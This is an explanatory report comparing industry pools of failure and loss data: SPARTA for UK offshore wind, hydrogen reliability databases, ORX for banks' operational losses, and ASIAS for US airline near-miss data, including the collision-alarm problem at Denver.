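Windpower International reports that SPARTA's organizers offered a free first year to persuade competitors to join, and that every owner and operator of a UK offshore wind farm had signed up by the time it went live in July 2015. ORE Catapult's Conaill Soraghan said the right people came to the first meeting partly because of the Crown Estate's influence. OREDA also had a powerful public body behind it at the start.

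SPARTA's members now pay a subscription and send figures for each wind farm every month. They can supply up to 159 indicators, such as lost production, outages and technicians' trips to turbines. In return they get more than 500 benchmarks, but they never see another company's records. This makes SPARTA more closed than OREDA, whose members can search each other's anonymised failure records.

At first, each operator defined availability in its own way, and ORE Catapult had to agree a common definition with each of them. Members also wrote their own scripts to calculate the indicators. ORE Catapult's *Portfolio Review 2019/20* (2021) describes a move to one central script, which should remove differences caused by misunderstandings or programming errors. ORE Catapult also does targeted audits.

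#### How SPARTA protects identities

SPARTA combines the farms' figures before members see them, but its public documents give no minimum number of contributors for a benchmark. A minimum would matter because if a benchmark is the average of two companies' figures, each company can use its own figure to work out the other's. With three companies, each can work out only the average of the other two.

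The pool is so small that a benchmark for one manufacturer would reveal a single farm's results. *Performance & Reliability Report 2025* (Yardley, Isaacs and Suryawanshi, 2026) counts 1,947 turbines at 31 farms, and only one of the farms uses turbines from the third manufacturer listed. SPARTA's public reports also leave out manufacturers' names, whereas OREDA tells its members who the manufacturers are.

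#### Coverage

SPARTA covered 93.7% of the UK's offshore wind capacity in its first full year, according to ORE Catapult. The share later fell to 77% (ORE Catapult, 2018) and then to 54% (2019/20 review). The number of farms in the pool hardly changed, from 21 in October 2016 to 20 in 2019/20, so the share seems to have fallen mainly because the industry grew. All nine owner-operators were still taking part around 2020, but some had not entered all their farms, so a subscription evidently doesn't oblige a member to contribute data from every farm.

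#### Failure rates or benchmarks?

SPARTA does produce rates, but they measure something slightly different from OREDA's. Yardley and colleagues report 63 forced outages per turbine in 2024/25, or more than one a week. A forced outage is any unplanned event, including an alarm, that requires the turbine to stop immediately. OREDA would not count a stop that needed only a restart and no repair.

The number of outages per turbine had been 26 two years earlier. Yardley and colleagues don't explain the rise, but major repairs became slightly less common over the same period, so a change in how some farms recorded alarms, or in which farms took part, seems more likely than a sharp fall in reliability.

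The figures on major repairs are closer to a failure rate. These repairs need a jack-up vessel, which stands on the seabed while it lifts heavy parts. They average 0.09 per turbine per year, or about 175 a year for 1,947 turbines. If the repairs were independent and the true rate constant, chance would rarely move a year's figure by more than about 15%. But the rate was 0.21 in 2021/22, according to ORE Catapult's *Portfolio Review 2021/22* (2023), and 0.08 the following year.

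One reason is that operators group repairs to save money on vessels. The average repair campaign covers 5.4 components, and some operators have postponed a repair to replace more parts at once. Repairs are also most common on farms three to six years old, when warranties typically end and owners want the manufacturer to pay for lasting faults. The rate therefore reflects when companies choose to repair turbines as well as how often turbines fail.

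*Monitoring performance data offshore windfarms* (Baken and Poodt, 2016), a review for the Dutch government, concluded that SPARTA was mainly a benchmarking system and that its data suited only fairly general research on whole systems. SPARTA has since doubled its number of indicators and now breaks outages down by component. In 2021/22, however, members could not identify the part responsible for 44% of outages in the transmission system, which carries power from the generator to the grid.

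The rates are still useful for planning vessel use and budgets. But the public reports give average repair rates without showing how much the rates vary between farms, so an outsider could not use them to build the kind of prior that OREDA's handbook method produces.

### Hydrogen: incidents without exposure

In hydrogen, by contrast, safety analysts badly need failure rates but have very little data. Kråkenes, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a reliability database for hydrogen equipment*, reviewed the existing sources and concluded that none of them was a reliability database. One American collection had more than 220 safety events, and a European one had more than 700. These collections help engineers learn how accidents happen, but they don't define equipment and failure modes precisely enough to calculate failure rates. They also lack exposure data, so engineers can't use them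 to work out how often accidents happen.

The Center for Hydrogen Safety, also part of AIChE, has a tool that gives members failure rates in return for their own failure data from refuelling stations. This resembles OREDA's bargain, but Kråkenes and colleagues judged the tool too unsystematic for a rigorous risk analysis. The center has also tried to reach agreement on rates without much data. In 2022 it invited people from the industry to its *Hydrogen Equipment and Component Failure Rates Workshop* to discuss rates for 10 to 15 components and vote on each one. Such a vote can make different companies' studies consistent without showing that the agreed rates are right.

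The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the University of Maryland are building a more detailed database, HyCReD. *Hydrogen Component Reliability Database (HyCReD)* (Saur, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reported 35 incidents, all from public sources or the laboratory's own research station. Two companies had signed confidentiality agreements, and four more agreements were in progress. Companies were interested but lacked the staff and money to document failures properly while keeping their stations running.

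HyCReD has a field for the number of similar components at a site, which an analyst needs to calculate exposure. Only two of the five incidents that Saur and colleagues describe in detail include that number.

The small number of hydrogen stations explains only part of the data shortage. Schaad, Tiebe and Groth (2025), in *A Framework for Transforming Process Control System Data*, describe a German test station with 14 pressure relief devices and one compressor. An American project had received data from 44 stations by 2020. If 44 stations like the German one ran all year, their relief devices would accumulate 5.4 million hours of exposure and their compressors 385,000. A year of complete records would be enough for a useful failure-rate estimate for relief devices, but not for compressors.

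Schaad and colleagues developed software to reduce the work of keeping such records. It checks the station's sensor readings once a day and logs any failure it detects. The first version can detect 16 failure events, 13 of which are relief valves failing to operate. It can't yet detect leaks, which matter most to a risk analyst, so a database filled this way would misrepresent what goes wrong.

#### SAFEN's way round the problem

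SAFEN (Safe Energy Carriers) is a joint industry project on hydrogen, ammonia and carbon capture, led by the Norwegian consultancy Safetec. It began in 2022 with 14 partners. In Safetec's *Proud initiator of SAFEN*, the project manager says that analysts' methods vary and that the differences can greatly affect how much land a facility needs. Energy companies therefore have a financial reason to want better numbers. Regulators also take part, including Havtil, which took over safety matters from the directorate that started OREDA.

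The project's first two phases had budgets of 10 million and 23 million Norwegian kroner. Even so, Fossan (2026) of Safetec says in *Probabilistic models delivered by SAFEN and HICON* that the project's failure data rarely come with a count of the equipment in use. Fossan concludes that the classical way of modelling leaks does not work here.

In the classical method, an analyst multiplies the number of valves by a failure rate per valve. SAFEN instead divides leaks into "failure cases", such as an overfilled tank or a badly assembled fitting, and the analyst judges which are credible at the facility. This can help the analyst find a specific remedy, such as overfill protection, when the classical method might only lead to a recommendation to use fewer valves. But the analyst still needs a frequency for each case, and Fossan acknowledges that some of the model's parameters may be hard to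 estimate from data.

SAFEN has also written a report with definitions and a list of fields for a database of leaks. The report is available only to participants (Safetec, *SAFEN*), so other hydrogen projects can't easily adopt the same terms.

#### A proposed hydrogen OREDA

Kråkenes and colleagues propose a pool called HYREDA, modeled on OREDA. Their example is a pressure swing adsorber, which purifies hydrogen. OREDA has a category for adsorbers but no failure data on them, so they used its rate for vessels in general, 91 critical failures per million hours. An earlier study had calculated the failure rate of a whole purification unit from its 20 valves alone. OREDA's boundary for vessels excludes inlet and outlet valves, so each figure omits many of the failures counted in the other.

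They considered adding hydrogen to OREDA itself but rejected the idea because OREDA's members already struggle to supply enough recent data for the existing categories, and oil companies would be paying for data they didn't need. They also suggest that OREDA may have succeeded partly because its members are similar.

They recommend that HYREDA start with fewer fields than OREDA to make data collection easier. Three of the four authors work at SINTEF, which used to manage OREDA and could hope to run a new pool, but they openly say how much patience a pool would take.

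### How the pools compare

| | OREDA | PERD | SPARTA | Hydrogen projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members must contribute | A minimum amount of data, or they risk exclusion | Obligations set by a committee; later, data of their choice | Monthly figures, though some withhold farms | Mostly voluntary |
| Shared taxonomy | Yes, later the basis of ISO 14224 | Yes, very detailed | Yes, for indicators and components | Several competing ones |
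| Members | 5 or 6 | More than 20 at first | 9 around 2020 | 14 in SAFEN at the start; 2 signed up to HyCReD by 2024 |
| Demand from safety studies | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong |

Demand from safety studies doesn't reliably predict which pools succeed. SPARTA has lasted more than ten years with little such demand, because members want to set targets and show investors how well their wind farms perform. Hydrogen analysts need failure rates for permits and safety distances, but they can use figures from oil and gas. Although those figures may be wrong for hydrogen, they let a project go ahead without anyone sharing data.

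A good taxonomy isn't enough either. PERD's was in some ways more rigorous than OREDA's, but PERD has produced the least of these pools. OREDA and SPARTA both started with data that companies could supply fairly easily and improved their definitions later. According to Baken and Poodt's report, SPARTA's founders began with figures for whole wind farms partly to make joining easy. Starting simply may therefore be better than perfecting the rules first, although two successes and one disappointment are weak evidence.

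OREDA is also the only one of these pools known to have put a member at risk of exclusion for not contributing. The Dutch government considered legally requiring wind farms to report data, but dropped the idea in 2016 because it saw too many pitfalls.

Even this comparison probably makes pooling look easier than it is, because companies that abandoned a project after a few meetings would probably have left no records like PERD's bylaws, papers and web pages.

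## How banks pool operational losses

Competing banks have shared records of their own failures since the early 2000s through ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association. The records cover fraud, system failures, processing errors and legal settlements. A bank that misled its customers cannot blame a supplier, whereas an oil company can blame at least some breakdowns on a pump's manufacturer. ORX originally supplied data for the models banks used to calculate their capital requirements. International rules have since dropped those models, but about 80 banks still contribute.

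### Why banks wanted each other's losses

Operational risk is the risk of losing money because a bank's processes, staff or systems fail, or because of an outside event such as a flood. It includes legal risk but not damage to the bank's reputation. Basel II, a set of international banking rules from 2004, made banks hold capital against it. The simplest method set that capital at 15% of the bank's gross income.

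Under Basel II's advanced approach, a bank could use its own model instead if its supervisor approved. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) explains that the model estimated how many losses a bank would have in a year and how large they would be. The bank then held enough capital to cover the losses of a year so bad that it should come only once in 1,000 years.

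A bank's own records were usually too short and sparse for this, according to *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), so the rules also required data from other banks. Banks had a financial reason to make the effort. *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, a Risk.net article from around the time ORX was founded, reported that the advanced approach could cut a bank's operational risk capital by 25% compared with the standardised one.

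### Growth and governance

ORX's founders chose Switzerland for its privacy and confidentiality laws. *ORX database expected early next year* (2002) counted 12 founding banks, though another Risk.net article, *ORX*, gives 10. The database was due to open in February 2003, more than six months late. According to *ORX seeks to double membership*, the chairman, Joe Sabatini of JP Morgan, thought ORX needed 20 to 30 members.

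It soon passed that target. *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* gives figures for the first five years. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) analyses the data up to 2017. Two ORX publications, *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade* (2024) and *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), give recent figures.

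| Date | Institutions | Loss events |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 or 12 | – |
| After five years | 36 | 63,554 |
| Data to 2017 | 74 | Over 700,000 |
| 2024 report | 82 | – |
| 2026 report | 79 | 1,292,110 |

ORX is a not-for-profit association owned by its members, who elect 11 directors for two-year terms. It employs more than 60 people, mostly in the UK. In 2026 members pay £47,250 a year, plus £59,500 when they join. ORX, like OREDA, requires more than payment. A firm must also be able to submit data that meets ORX's standards, and under the early plans a bank could see data only for the categories of business in which it had supplied its own losses.

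### What a bank has to report

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) set out ORX's rules. Members had to report every operational loss of €20,000 or more, from all their banking activities in every country where they operated. Every quarter they resubmitted their whole loss history, so they could correct old records and add costs that had emerged since. ORX still collects data quarterly.

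Each record gave the amount lost, the business line, the type of event, the product, the process and the country. It also gave the dates when the event happened, when the bank discovered it and when the loss first entered the accounts. For losses of €10 million or more, members added details such as the alleged causes and the bank's role. The 2025 edition of ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* adds a newer classification of events and causes, and flags for themes that span several types of event or cause.

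Banks also need a rule for what counts as one event. Suppose a bank mis-sells insurance to 10,000 customers and refunds €400 to each. If the bank counted each refund separately, all of them would fall below the threshold and it would report nothing to the pool. Laycock's rules treat refunds with a common cause as a single event, so the bank reports one loss of €4 million.

Operational losses are hardest to separate from credit losses. If a borrower lies to get a loan and never repays it, the bank has suffered both a fraud and a bad debt. Members had to check credit losses above €500,000 for an operational cause and flag those that had one, so that no bank held capital against the same loss twice. ORX accepted that banks might classify these losses differently.

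Members reported gross income as their measure of exposure. A bank that left out its American losses also had to leave out its American income, which kept the two figures consistent. But income is a rough measure of how many chances a bank has for an operational failure. A bank that raises its fees earns more without processing any more payments, so its loss rate appears to fall.

ORX counts a loss only once it has gone through the bank's accounts. This gives its records one advantage over equipment records, because staff can choose not to write up a sticking valve, but it is harder to leave a €5 million payment out of accounts that auditors check. The drawback is that the pool contains no near misses, such as when a bank sends €50 million to the wrong account and gets it all back before booking a loss.

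### Hiding the bank and protecting it in court

ORX's staff tested each submission. When a record looked doubtful, PwC, the accounting firm, asked the bank about it and passed on the answer, so the staff did not need to know which bank had sent it. A working group then decided whether the data was good enough to release. Members were also expected to get an independent review of their data every year.

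Banks reported the country of each loss, but ORX grouped countries into regions before showing the data to other members. It also added new members' historical losses only in special rounds with at least four banks. If only one bank's history had been added, anyone could have compared the new release with the previous one and picked out that bank's entire record.

A bank that left ORX could not withdraw its data, because the remaining members could have worked out which records were its own by seeing which ones disappeared. This differs from OREDA's ten-year rule, which stops former members from using the pool's data.

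These measures hide a bank's identity better for ordinary losses than for famous ones. The data Aldasoro and colleagues used gave each loss's region, business line, type, amount and dates, and whether the bank was large, medium or small. A reader of the financial press could probably match a billion-euro settlement to a bank from these details, though the settlement would usually be public by then.

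Open lawsuits are more sensitive. When a bank expects to lose a case, it sets money aside in its accounts as a provision. If the other side's lawyers learned the amount, they would know how much the bank was prepared to pay. Laycock's rules therefore let members wait until a case was settled before reporting the provision, unless they had already made it public. This probably made it easier for banks to join, but some of the largest losses reach the pool years late as a result.

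Many losses are slow to appear even without this exemption. Aldasoro and colleagues found that losses entered the accounts an average of 435 days after the event. The average was 199 days for fraud by outsiders and 827 days for improper business practices, such as mis-selling. A pool's most recent years can therefore look better than they were. ORX's 2026 report put total losses for 2025 at their lowest in five years, but some of that year's misconduct has probably not been discovered yet.

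Aldasoro and colleagues found a large rise in the cost of improper business practices after the 2008 financial crisis, mostly at large banks. This is good evidence that members reported embarrassing losses from their own misconduct. But regulators and courts had already exposed many of these cases, so it is weaker evidence that banks report internal fraud that outsiders don't know about.

### Moving a loss from one bank to another

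A small bank can't simply copy a large bank's losses into its model. Na, Couto Miranda and colleagues (2005), in *Data Scaling for Operational Risk Modelling*, proposed adjusting them for size with a power law:

L = s^λ × L₀

Here L is a business's total loss in a period, s is its gross income, and L₀ is the loss of a standard business with an income of 1. The exponent λ determines how fast losses grow with size. Doubling income doubles losses if λ is 1, but raises them by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. Na and colleagues applied the same idea to the number of losses and to the size of each one.

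To scale a loss from one bank to another, an analyst multiplies it by the ratio of the second bank's income to the first's, raised to the power λ. Suppose a bank with an income of €36 billion loses €30 million in a fraud, and a bank with an income of €4 billion wants to use that loss in its model. With λ at 0.5, the factor is (4/36)^0.5, or one third, and the scaled loss is €10 million. With λ at 1, the scaled loss is €3.3 million. The smaller bank's capital could therefore depend heavily on the estimate of λ.

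Na and colleagues estimated the power-law exponent λ from weekly losses in the business units of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and in business lines at other, anonymous institutions. A power law becomes a straight line with slope λ on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted it by linear regression. They checked whether the average loss and the standard deviation of losses gave the same slope, as their theory requires, and reported a strong relationship between losses and income.

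The data covered only six business units and eight business lines. Comparing different business lines can also confuse the effect of size with that of the type of work, because retail banking and corporate finance fail in different ways. The formula also assumes that size is the only lasting difference between businesses, so it ignores differences such as how careful their staff are. Cope and Labbi, in *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, later used ORX data to test the effects of size and region, and allowed the effect of size to differ between small and large losses.

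### The losses below the threshold

A reporting threshold saves members from writing up thousands of trivial errors, but it distorts the data. Suppose a bank has 1,000 losses a year, 900 of €5,000 and 100 of €100,000. The true average is €14,500. The pool receives only the 100 large losses, so an analyst who treats its data as complete will undercount the losses and calculate an average of €100,000.

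The error is worse if the analyst multiplies the pool's average loss by the bank's own full count of losses. A thousand losses of €100,000 come to €100 million a year, almost seven times the true total of €14.5 million.

*Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes the usual correction. The analyst fits a curve to the loss sizes, allowing for the missing losses below the threshold, and uses it to estimate what share is missing. If the curve puts 90% of losses below the threshold, the analyst divides the 100 observed losses by 0.1 and gets back to 1,000.

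This works only if the curve has the right shape where the analyst has no data. A pool could help by asking members how many small losses they had, without any details. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) tested this idea with 2,000 simulated samples, each covering 14 years, and thresholds that hid between 2.5% and 20% of losses. Adding the count of small losses made estimates of the hidden share much less biased and less variable. The simulations fitted the correct type of curve, which a real analyst would not know. Laycock's rules did not call for such a count.

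Differences in bank size make the threshold harder to correct for. In the earlier example with λ at 0.5, the larger bank must multiply the smaller bank's losses by three before using them. This raises the smaller bank's €20,000 threshold to €60,000, while the larger bank's threshold stays at €20,000. The combined data then contains the larger bank's losses between €20,000 and €60,000 but none of the smaller bank's. An analyst who scales the losses must therefore scale each bank's threshold as well.

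Public collections are much more biased toward large losses. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* gives a threshold of $1 million for one commercial database of publicly known losses. Such a database can help a bank imagine what might go wrong, but it greatly exaggerates the size of a typical loss.

### What 700,000 losses could establish

Aldasoro and colleagues used the pooled data to estimate the one-in-1,000-year loss for all 74 banks together. They sorted the losses by business line and event type, then tried two methods that Basel II's advanced approach allowed. The first used a formula based on the average and spread of past losses. The second fitted one distribution to the number of losses and another, which allowed for extremely large values, to their size, and combined the two.

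| Method | Expected annual loss | One-in-1,000-year loss | Share of 2017 gross income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | €24 billion | €57 billion | 5.7% |
| Fitted distributions | €45 billion | €117 billion | 11.8% |

The last column gives the estimated one-in-1,000-year loss. The second method's estimate is twice the first's, even though both used the same records. Seventy-four banks over 16 years provide at most 1,184 bank-years, and fewer in practice because many banks joined late. Even a pool this large contains roughly one year with a loss that severe, so the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve the analyst chooses.

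The two methods' estimates of expected losses differ by almost a factor of two, which is also worrying because an average year should be much easier to estimate than an extreme one.

Both results are below the 15% of income that Basel II's simplest method required, and Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that this method was quite conservative. But the results combine 74 banks, so one bank's terrible year is partly offset by ordinary years at the others. A single bank would probably need a larger share of its income.

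### After the capital models went

Aldasoro and colleagues saw the wide range of results as some support for Basel III, the next set of rules, which ended banks' choice of model. The Bank for International Settlements dates the removal of internal models from its framework to January 2023. Banks now calculate the minimum with a standard formula based mainly on the size of their business. The formula can also include a bank's own past losses, but not losses at other banks. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI (2023), allows only two standardised methods.

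The rule that led to ORX's creation was therefore gone, but its banks did not leave in large numbers. The 2026 report covers 79 banks, compared with 74 in the data up to 2017 and 82 in the 2024 report. Mergers or departures could explain the small recent fall.

ORX anticipated the change and adapted to it. *Advancing operational and non-financial risk data exchange* said that members now needed data to manage risk, "not only for capital modelling". Banks use the pool to compare themselves with their peers and to test scenarios of serious losses. In 2015 ORX started an exchange for insurers, which has more than 20 participants. It also sells separate services on cyber risk, scenarios and publicly reported losses.

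Banks also have little to gain by leaving. A member that has already built its reporting system would save the annual fee and some staff time, but the loss data it had submitted would stay in the pool.

The case only partly tests whether a pool can survive without regulation, because regulators still require much of the underlying work. The European Union chose to leave past losses out of its capital formula, but banks above a certain size must still keep a ten-year record of them, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025). The BIS disclosure template covers ten years of losses above €20,000, the same threshold that ORX set. A bank that must keep these records anyway can share them with little extra work, whereas Total had to spend two years assembling data for OREDA.

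Capital is still one reason banks pool loss data. Forty-three members took part in ORX's *Capital Benchmark 2026* (2026), which compares how much capital banks hold against operational risk. Britain has postponed its version of Basel III until 2027, so some banks can still use the old models.

A newer product may show how much banks value the loss data itself. ORX's *From insight to impact* (2026) offers firms its annual loss reports, classifications and forum invitations for £10,250 a year, without asking them to contribute losses. A bank that mainly wants to compare itself with the industry could switch and save £37,000 a year, but it would lose access to individual loss records.

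## How competing airlines pool near-miss data

American airlines pool records even of flights on which nothing went badly wrong, whereas banks report a loss to ORX only after it has gone through their accounts. Since 2007 the airlines have contributed flight-recorder data and employees' safety reports to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). The non-profit MITRE Corporation operates it for the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Analysts can use these records to work out how often planes get into certain kinds of danger, but predicting from them how often planes will crash is much harder.

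### From accidents to near misses

Two airliners crashed in the United States in 1996, killing 340 people. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry, began work the following year with the goal of cutting fatal accidents by 80%, according to a timeline from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. CAST worked mainly from past accidents. In 2007 it reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%, which left fewer accidents to learn from. ASIAS began that October as a way to find hazards earlier.

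In 2009, a Colgan Air plane stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York. Congress then ordered an audit of ASIAS, which the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published as *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). The auditors noted that Colgan, a small airline, had no fully working programme for analysing its flight data. Crash investigators thought it might have benefited from other airlines' records of the same type of aircraft, including stall warnings.

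ASIAS says seven airlines signed up at the start, while the auditors count 11. The January 2013 figures below also come from the auditors. The 2007 flight count and the March 2020 figures come from a report to Congress by the FAA (2020):

| Date | Airlines | Flights with recorder data | Safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 or 11 | Under 1 million | – |
| January 2013 | 44 | Over 9 million | Over 136,000 |
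| March 2020 | 45 | Over 31 million | 500,000 |

By September 2020, 41 airlines were taking part, and the FAA said they accounted for 99% of airline operations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021). More than 220 operators, including business-jet and helicopter operators, have now signed agreements.

### What goes into the pool and who controls it

Most of the confidential data comes from two programmes that airlines run for their own use. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline downloads recordings from its planes after ordinary flights and searches them for events such as approaches flown too fast. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots, mechanics and other employees report hazards and their own mistakes.

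MITRE can combine these records with radar tracks, air traffic controllers' reports and weather data. A recording might show that a plane left its assigned course, and the pilot might explain in a report that the crew had misheard an instruction. Airlines agreed to this flight-by-flight matching only in 2015, eight years after ASIAS began.

MITRE has to match each report to its flight, which makes anonymity harder. Airlines remove crew and company names before they submit data. When MITRE receives the data, it removes identifying details such as the plane's tail number. According to the FAA, further procedures encrypt and strip out flight-specific information before analysts use the combined data.

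Each airline still owns its data, and no other participant can access it directly, whereas OREDA's members can search each other's records. Airlines can compare their own results with an industry average, as wind-farm operators do in SPARTA.

An Executive Board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions ran the pool in its early years. The board had to approve every analysis, and it sent the results to teams such as CAST, which decided whether anyone should act. ASIAS became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST) in 2024, and USAST is now responsible for protecting participants' trust. Under the ASIAS principles, participants may use the data only to identify, monitor and reduce system-wide safety problems, and nobody may use it punitively.

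### Protecting the person and protecting the data

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is much older than ASIAS and takes reports directly from individuals, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975, but it could also punish the people who submitted reports. NASA took over the reports that August because it had no enforcement role, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009).

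ASRS protects the reporter in two ways. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will also waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by that person in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

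ASAP lets airline employees report their own violations without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. AIN (2009) reported that government auditors had found inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme. The auditors told the FAA to emphasise that ASAP was not an amnesty.

ASIAS offers narrower protection, which covers the pooled data but not the event itself. The FAA can't use an airline's submission to punish it, but the ASIAS principles don't rule out penalties for a violation that an inspector discovers independently.

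An FAA order from October 2026 generally exempts information shared voluntarily through USAST from freedom-of-information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The exemption can last indefinitely, but it does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA may also still release anonymised or combined data. ASRS continues separately under its own rules.

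### Why a count of reports is not a rate

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of data. An airline makes 100,000 flights a year, and 500 of them have an unstable approach, in which the plane is too fast, too high or badly lined up for landing. Pilots report one in ten, so the airline receives 50 reports. The next year, the airline improves its training and encourages pilots to report more. Unstable approaches fall to 400, but pilots now report one in five, so it receives 80 reports.

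Reports have risen by 60% while unstable approaches have fallen by 20%. Calculating reports per 100,000 flights doesn't help, because the airline doesn't know what share of events its pilots reported. For this reason, the National Research Council concluded that voluntary reports cannot produce statistically valid measures of aviation safety.

Flight recorders capture uneventful flights as well as dangerous ones. If an airline analyses every recording, it can count both the unstable approaches and the flights that could have had one. The airline in the example would correctly find that its rate had dropped from 0.5% to 0.4%.

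Many recordings are missing. In 2013 ASIAS had voluntary reports or recorder data from airlines that flew 95% of US airline operations, but recorder data for only about 41% of operations. Some airlines had no FOQA programme, and some older planes lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

MITRE thought the sample was large enough to represent American airlines as a whole, but it included no recorder data for some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. More recordings of large jets would not have shown how often small turboprops had safety problems.

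Recordings also can't show what a pilot was thinking, so reports are valuable even though they don't show how often events happen. MITRE uses them as signs of possible risk, alongside data that doesn't depend on someone choosing to report.

### Collision alarms at Denver

ASIAS helped analyse a long-running problem at Denver International Airport, where runways 16L and 16R are parallel and only 2,600 feet apart. After a runway project finished in 2004, planes approaching these runways began to receive many collision alarms, according to the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II Alerts at Denver International Airport* (2022).

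The alarm system, TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft. It gives pilots a traffic advisory when another plane is close, and a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend, when it calculates a risk of collision. Its designers did not allow for planes that approach so close together at such a high airport, so it often gives unnecessary alarms there. A pilot who follows one may have to abandon a landing, and pilots who get used to ignoring these alarms may also ignore a real one.

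CAST recommended changes in 2010 to reduce resolution advisories. In June 2019 controllers introduced a height difference of 1,000 feet between planes approaching the two runways. The FAA found that planes then received fewer advisories while converging but more on final approach, so the overall rate stayed about the same. Anyone who had counted only the advisories during convergence would have thought the change had worked.

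The FAA also found that in about 17% of operations, crews had set the system to a mode that gives only traffic advisories while the planes were still converging. This figure is a proper rate because its denominator is all the flights in the analysis.

The setting also affects the count of resolution advisories. If crews on 170 of 1,000 flights have switched them off, only the other 830 flights can produce one. The count would fall if more crews switched them off, even with planes flying just as close together.

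The FAA also reports that about 20% of aircraft on approach switched to the reduced mode after a resolution advisory, but this figure is harder to interpret. If it means 20% of all aircraft on approach, at least one approach in five set off an advisory. If it means 20% of the aircraft that received an advisory, the overall rate of advisories could be much lower.

In 2022, ASIAS analysts supported an FAA and industry team assessing the collision risk. The team's work led to a new approach to runway 16R, angled 3 degrees from the old one. It took effect on 30 November 2023, according to the FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R*. The angle adds roughly 320 feet of spacing for every nautical mile from the point where the course meets the runway's line, so five nautical miles out, the planes would be about 4,200 feet apart instead of 2,600.

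The FAA said studies had shown that the offset would prevent resolution advisories. Neither of its notices gives the rate of advisories per flight before or after the change, so readers can't calculate how much it helped. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that the FAA, the airlines and the airport had not released incident numbers.

The newspaper also cited experts inside and outside the government who said the problem had remained unresolved largely to satisfy airlines' economic interests. Some changes would have reduced the number of planes that could land, and others would have taken more time and fuel. The industry had recognised the hazard by 2010, but the companies that would have to pay for a solution also had a say in choosing it.

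### What inspectors cannot see

Because the FAA promised not to use ASIAS for enforcement, most of its inspectors cannot see the confidential data. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74% of the 292 who knew about ASIAS said national trends would improve their oversight. For example, an inspector who knew that a type of plane often had unstable approaches elsewhere could look for the same problem at the airline they oversee.

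The FAA replied that airlines had never provided the data for surveillance, but it agreed to all four of the auditors' recommendations, including one to give inspectors access to anonymised national trends. It had first promised to share such trends by 2010, then moved the date to 2015. In a follow-up report in 2021, the auditors found that inspectors still had no access to national trends, and the FAA again agreed to provide better data.

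The FAA has good reason to be cautious, because airlines take part voluntarily and could stop. But a national trend that combines data from many airlines reveals far less about any one airline than that airline's own recordings would, so the long delay is hard to justify by that risk alone.

The auditors also found in 2021 that the FAA had no robust process for deciding which requests to analyse first. The FAA agreed with their recommendation on priorities too. In 2013 the FAA had planned to estimate the likelihood of each dangerous situation and its precursors by 2018, but by 2021 it didn't expect to have full predictive capabilities until 2025.

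The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) calls the work of ASIAS and CAST valuable for managing immediate risks, but its committee found that they mainly monitored known problems by flagging flights that exceeded set limits. The committee recommended bringing in outside experts and newer methods, and doubted that the partnership was the best place to look for unrecognised hazards. ASIAS now says it also uses machine learning to find unfamiliar patterns, which could answer part of this criticism.

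From 2007 to 2013, CAST identified 76 safety improvements, only five of which came from confidential ASIAS data. But in 2014 it adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident or incident prompting them.

### Do near misses predict accidents?

Airlines can learn from near misses even if the number of near misses doesn't predict the number of crashes. The National Research Council gives the example of an engine that fails during take-off. A crew that reacts correctly should be able to avoid an accident, and other pilots can learn from how the crew responded.

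In the simplest case, a risk model calculates an accident rate by multiplying the rate of a precursor, such as planes coming too close together, by the probability that the precursor ends in an accident. Recorder and radar data can supply the precursor rate, but the probability has to come from past accidents or from a model of what could happen next.

In 2009 the National Research Council found that nobody had proved that any of the alternative measures then in use was a precursor of fatal accidents. Even changes in the rates of incidents and non-fatal accidents had not been shown to predict changes in the fatal accident rate. ASIAS was two years old at the time and its collection is much larger now, so this finding does not settle what its data could show today.

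Any such test would be slow because crashes are rare. Suppose a country has one fatal airline accident every five years on average, and a programme based on near misses halves the risk. The chance of ten years without an accident would be about 37% with the programme and 14% without it, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the programme worked. The 83% fall that CAST reported in 2007 can't show whether ASIAS works, because it came before ASIAS had done any studies.

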